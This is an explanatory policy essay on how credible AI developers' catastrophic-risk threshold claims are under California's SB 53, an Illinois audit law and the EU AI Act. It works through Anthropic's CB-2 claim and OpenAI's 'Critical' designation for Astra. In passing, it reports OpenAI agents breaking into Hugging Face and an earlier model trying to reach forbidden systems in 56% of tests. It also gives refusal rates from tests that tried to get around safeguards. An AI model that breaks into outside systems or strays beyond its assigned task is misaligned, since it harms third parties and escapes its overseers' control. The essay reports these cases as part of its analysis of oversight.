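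The First Amendment limits what a US state can force a developer to publish. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts review most other compelled statements much more strictly.

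In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that made large platforms report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that these reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

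The same court's ruling a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI safety. It kept an injunction against a California rule that made online businesses write reports assessing whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The state had promised to keep the reports confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. In November 2025, the court also temporarily blocked a California law requiring large companies to report their financial risks from climate change, while letting a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions proceed. The court gave no reasons, but the outcome fits a distinction between measuring something and giving an opinion on how dangerous it is.

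Developers could use these rulings against a requirement to assess catastrophic risk, a subject of fierce public disagreement. California could answer that it is regulating a dangerous product, and that a weapons test has little in common with a policy on hate speech. It could most easily defend a duty to report facts, such as which version of the model the developer tested, what the model scored and whether that score exceeds a threshold in the developer's own framework. A duty to estimate the probability of a disaster would be harder to defend.

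A ban on false statements has a firmer constitutional basis than a disclosure requirement, as two cases about charity fundraisers show. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had collected went to charity. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), it let Illinois sue fundraisers for fraud after they allegedly told donors that a significant share of each dollar would go to veterans, while keeping 85% for themselves. The fraud claim left fundraisers free to choose what to say as long as they didn't mislead donors.

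The Constitution protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. False advertising has no such protection, so California could probably penalize a developer that uses a misleading system card to win customers. But if a scientist made a mistaken remark about extinction on a podcast, a court might require proof that the scientist knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. SB 53 does not include that requirement. Adding it for remarks outside required reports and marketing would make the ban on misleading statements easier to defend and give developers less reason to keep their scientists quiet.

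## Judging whether a threshold claim is credible under a given law

A customer, journalist or official usually has to decide how far to believe a system card before any court or auditor has examined it. It helps to ask six questions in this order:

1. Is the claim specific enough to be false? If no record or test could contradict it, nobody can penalize the developer for it, and it tells the reader almost nothing.
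2. Did the developer have to test? If it could lawfully skip the test, "we found no dangerous ability" may mean that it hardly looked.
3. Does the claim serve the developer's interest? If making the claim costs more than it brings in, a liar would have no reason to make it.
4. Could an audit or a leak expose a lie, and when? Employees who have seen the evidence and can safely report it count as well as auditors.
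5. Would the penalty exceed the gain, after allowing for the chance that the developer gets away with it?
6. Could exposure come before the harm? A fine in 2029 may deter a lie in 2026, but it doesn't help someone who relied on the lie in 2027.

A claim that hurts the developer can be credible without audits. A claim that serves the developer's interest needs either a real chance that a misleading statement will be exposed, with a penalty large enough to deter it, or support from an outsider who has seen the evidence.

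### Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2

The claim is specific enough to be false, though proving it false would be hard. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, reproduces a detailed version of the definition. It requires that a well-resourced team be able to use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Testers could give the model to a good team without such a specialist and see how far the team gets with a harmless substitute for the real task.

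Anthropic has changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 while saying that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. A reader who knew only the old wording would have expected the model to be above the threshold.

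Anthropic describes its change to the CB-2 threshold as a clarification of what it had always meant. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways the model could help. Either way, a claim that a model is "below CB-2" means little unless the reader knows which version Anthropic used.

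Anthropic's legal duty to test comes largely from its own documents, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. CB-2 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. That framework is therefore the first place to check whether Anthropic committed to a test it is suspected of skipping.

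Anthropic discloses a fair amount about its testing. For Mythos 5.1, it used human experts and two automated tasks relevant to CB-2, one that involved designing RNA sequences and one that concerned the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. Some outside readers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but complained that the finding depended on the judgement of a few experts. They also questioned whether Anthropic had given the model enough computing time on the RNA task to show what it could do.

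For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relies mainly on the comparison with Mythos 5.1. It held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", but it gives no such warning about CB-2 in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card. If Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from a model whose status was uncertain, its own status is uncertain too. Small differences can also add up. If CB-2 were at 100 on some scale and Mythos 5 at 90, three successors, each four points above the last, would reach 102 without any single comparison looking alarming.

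The claim serves Anthropic's interest, but perhaps less than it seems to. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 its expanded biology safeguards anyway, so the claim spares it only any other measures CB-2 would require, though those could still be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and announcing its first CB-2 model two months before the sale could have alarmed investors.

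Anthropic also published embarrassing facts in the same period. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that the company had disclosed attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such admissions are some evidence of honesty, but a company planning a large lie might also make small admissions to gain trust.

The external testing Anthropic cites in its risk findings concerned AI research, so outsiders saw little that bears on CB-2. METR's earlier review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report shows what outside support could look like. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark which of its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. It published one review of the text it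 had first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. A review by a biosecurity group with similar access to the CB-2 evidence would support Anthropic's claim more than anything in SB 53 does.

Independent scientists can't easily check the released model, because its safeguards block many of the requests they would need to make. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards, and one of them might notice an ability that Anthropic had denied. Otherwise, a lie would probably come out only if an employee reported it.

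SB 53's maximum penalty is far too small to deter a lie that is worth a lot to the developer, so it hardly affects whether the claim is credible. A lie might also be exposed too late, because Anthropic released the model on the day it published the system card. If no employee spoke up, an attack could be the first clear sign that the claim was false.

Anthropic's threshold claim is probably sincere and probably true, but most of the reasons to believe it come from the company's own disclosures. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the results, protects safety staff who contradict it, and imposes a small fine for lying. These provisions would do little to persuade someone who distrusts Anthropic.

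### The same claim in Illinois and the EU

Several answers change under other laws. The table assumes that a developer with a turnover of $40 billion would gain $200 million by lying.

| Question | California | Illinois, from 2028 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific enough to be false? | Yes, but the developer writes the definition | Same as California | Yes, and the Commission can ask for more detail |
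| Did the developer have to test? | As far as its framework promises | Same, but an auditor checks | Yes, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Does the claim serve its interest? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What could expose a lie? | Mainly a leak | A leak or the yearly audit | A leak, a request for information or a test by the Commission |
| Would the penalty exceed the gain? | No | No | Yes, if detection is likely enough |
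| Could exposure come before the harm? | Only through a leak | Yes, if the audit comes soon enough | Yes, if the Commission asks early |

Illinois's law makes a lie much more likely to be exposed, because an auditor could read the experts' notes and find out whether any of them thought Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2. But the auditor would have to accept Anthropic's definition, and the fine would still be too small to deter the lie. Even if the auditor examined every claim and caught 80% of the false ones, the penalty would need to be $250 million.

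The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission can demand documents and appoint experts to test a model. It could ask Anthropic to name everyone on the assessment team who thought the model had reached CB-2, a question that would be hard to evade through careful wording. The maximum fine for a misleading answer, $1.2 billion for the developer in the table, is enough to deter a lie if the chance of catching it is at least one in six, but the fine deters little if the Commission rarely asks such questions.

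Anthropic's provider in Europe is a subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, so the company might argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts when setting the maximum fine. If that turnover were $4 billion, the maximum would be $120 million, which is less than the gain. The argument might fail, because EU competition law usually counts the whole group's turnover.

The two laws could work well together. If an Illinois auditor reported a problem, the Commission would know what to ask about and could impose a much larger fine for a misleading answer.

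### OpenAI's claim that Astra is Critical

OpenAI's claim needs less outside support because making it went against the company's interests. US courts normally exclude second-hand statements as hearsay, but when the speaker can't testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Similarly, if OpenAI had known that Astra was below Critical, it would have had little reason to accept restrictions it could have avoided.

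Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of these restrictions, including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI needed better isolation regardless of the designation, because it had just learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

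The designation could also bring OpenAI money, because it advertises the model's strength. A five-week delay might cost a large developer about $190 million. If the designation persuaded investors to pay 1% more for the shares OpenAI sells to raise $20 billion, OpenAI would gain $200 million, which would offset the delay, and the claim would no longer be against its interest. The designation might also attract security firms as customers or make OpenAI look responsible after the Hugging Face attack.

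Exaggerating a model's dangers is easier to expose than concealing them, though. Sceptics can ask for a demonstration, and a new attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that a model has dangerous abilities, while no single demonstration can show that it lacks them. Defenders with access to Astra's full abilities would probably notice if the model were ordinary. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements that overstate or understate catastrophic risk, so inventing a danger could be a violation too. The designation is therefore credible even without a serious penalty.

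But the reassurances that came with it don't deserve the same trust. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a driver caught with 19 kilograms of cocaine had confessed but said the drugs belonged to another man. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker.

OpenAI cited test results to help justify releasing Astra. The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also stayed within its assigned task in tests designed to draw it toward forbidden systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of comparable tests. These claims serve OpenAI's interest, so readers should apply all six questions to them. The claims are at least specific, and OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of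 changes to the system card, which helps readers notice when it revises a claim.

A company can also make a damaging admission late. OpenAI said it announced its first conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it. If dated test logs showed that staff had reached the same conclusion a month earlier, the claim about Astra would still be true, but OpenAI's account of when it knew would be false.

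### When an honest developer is wrong

Anthropic's February risk report contained a mistake that a penalty for lying could not have prevented. According to The Next Web, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

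Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it assessed its risks in February. It later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of February's risk from "very low" to "low". Nothing in this account suggests the company lied. An auditor who relied on the safety logs would probably have missed the problem too, because the system had not recorded this traffic. To find it, the auditor would have needed to list every way people could reach the models and check the filters on each one.

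The table shows how much honesty matters when tests are weak, by giving the chance that a model is above a threshold even though its developer says it is below. It assumes that 30% of models of a certain kind are above the threshold and that the tests never raise false alarms. Developers say their model is below the threshold if their tests find nothing, or if the tests find the ability and they lie about it.

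| | Tests miss half of dangerous models | Tests miss one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Half of developers would lie about a bad result | 24% | 19% |
| No developer would lie | 18% | 4% |

Ending all lying reduces the danger from 24% to 18% if the tests are weak, and from 19% to 4% with the better tests. Penalties for lying are therefore most useful when developers also have to test well.

The threshold itself can also be wrong. CB-2 assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to making new weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) challenges a related assumption about tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If people without specialist training can do more than developers assume, an honest and accurate test result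 could still make readers feel too safe.

Developers can reduce the damage from such mistakes by adding safeguards before they are sure they need them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic as saying it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step.

### Credible or just carefully worded?

The strongest argument for these laws is that a lie about a threshold is hard to keep secret. Scientists run the tests, managers approve the text, and claims about later models may depend on the original lie. If 20 employees know the truth and each has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will. SB 53 protects safety staff who report. Exposure could bring investor lawsuits and lost customers as well as a fine. Developers also publish some precise claims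 that their own records could contradict, such as Anthropic's score of 55.8% on its AI research test, and a company that expects to make such claims for years has a lot to lose from a single lie.

The strongest case against these laws is that developers don't need to lie, because they control the thresholds, the tests and the summaries. Anthropic may have had good reasons to reword CB-2, but under the new wording, a model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers stayed below the threshold. A ban on false statements doesn't prevent a company from openly changing its definition, and higher fines could encourage vagueness, so the laws could make developers' statements more accurate but less informative.

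The two sides disagree partly about facts that researchers could collect:

- **How often do developers loosen a threshold as their models approach it?** Researchers could compare every revision with the test results at the time. If developers tightened their definitions as often as they loosened them, the critics' case would be weaker.
- **Do internal records match public claims?** Documents from California's suit against OpenAI and the first Illinois audits could provide evidence. If safety teams mostly agreed with what their companies published, the laws' supporters would have a stronger case.
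- **Do employees report false claims?** SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information about employees' reports every year from 2027. A low number could mean that there was little to report or that employees were afraid, so confidential surveys would help too.
- **Do claims become vaguer when the risk of exposure rises?** Researchers could compare each developer's system cards from before and after Illinois audits begin.

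For now, the critics have the better evidence, because a developer has already reworded a threshold. The supporters' case depends largely on employees who may never speak up and on audits that don't begin until 2028.
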